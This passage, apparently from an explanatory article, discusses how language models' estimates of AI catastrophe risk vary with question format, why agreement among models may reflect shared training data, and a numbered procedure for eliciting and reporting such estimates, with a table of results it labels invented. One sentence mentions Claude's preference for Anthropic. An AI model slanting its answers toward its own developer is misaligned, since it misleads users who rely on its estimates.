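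This shows how much an estimate depends on its format. Suppose the answers range from 18% to 22% in one case and from 2% to 40% in another. Both ranges have a midpoint near 20%, but a decision that depends on whether the risk exceeds 10% is much safer in the first case. The range can also reveal a misunderstanding. In the ransom example, asking separately for the average among victims who pay and among all victims would have exposed the ambiguity.

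Some evidence suggests that models' estimates are accurate on related questions with known answers. Lorenz and Fritz had models predict how often AI agents succeed at hacking tests, and GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about five percentage points on average. But the prompts included the results of similar agents, so the models could place each new agent between known ones, and no comparable results exist for AI catastrophes.

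However, a narrow range of estimates may only mean that every format produces the same error. In the sea-level study, GPT-5.1 and Claude both estimated that the ice sheets would add about 65 millimetres to sea level by 2050 under strong warming, while the median human expert expected 120. The experts could be wrong, but the agreement between the models doesn't establish which estimate is right.

Estimates of AI risk are especially open to this objection, because models' training data includes the published surveys. Kauk found that answers varied less among models released since March 2026, with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points compared with 5.5 for earlier models. Newer models may estimate the risk better, or they may share more training data, including other people's estimates. Kauk suggests testing whether the answers persist when developers leave published estimates out of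 the training data.

The range of estimates across formats is therefore best treated as a minimum for the uncertainty. A wide range is a good reason to distrust any single estimate, but an estimate can still be wrong when the range is narrow. Using models from several developers helps to detect biases such as Claude's preference for Anthropic, but not errors that all the models learned from the same sources.

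### How to ask and what to report

Someone who wants a risk estimate from a model can take these precautions:

1. Write one definition of the event, one statement of today's date and one summary of the evidence, and use them in every prompt. Leave out opinions and irrelevant details about the user.
2. Ask in both directions, in separate conversations. One prompt asks for the probability by a given year, and another asks for the year by which the event reaches a given probability, with "never" as a possible answer.
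3. In further separate conversations, ask for the probability that the event does *not* happen by that year, and for the probability by at least one earlier and one later year. For a small risk, also ask for odds.
4. If the model names a year, ask in a new conversation for the probability by that year.
5. Repeat each question about ten times, and use models from more than one developer.
6. Only then ask the questions together in one conversation, in more than one order. Keep these results apart from the others.
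7. Report the spread, and state which format the main number came from, along with the model, the date and any conversion to a yearly rate.

The table shows invented results for one model, again counted from 2026. For answers about another year, the last column is based on a constant yearly chance.

| Question | Average answer | Implied chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2050? | 20% | 20% |
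| Chance that it does not happen by 2050? | 74% | 26% |
| Chance by 2038? | 11% | 21% |
| Year by which the chance reaches 20%? | 2038 | 36% |
| Odds of it happening by 2050? | 1 in 8 | 12.5% |
| Chance by 2050, all questions together? | 22% | 22% |

A fair summary would give the model's estimate as 20% by 2050 and explain that it came from a fixed-year question asked in separate conversations. It would add that other formats gave 12.5% to 36%, and that the 36% assumes a constant yearly chance. That range is equivalent to yearly rates of 0.55% to 1.84%. The summary should also mention that the model gave an 11% chance by 2038 when asked about that year, but answered 2038 when asked which year the chance would reach 20%. Those two answers contradict each other even without assuming a constant rate.
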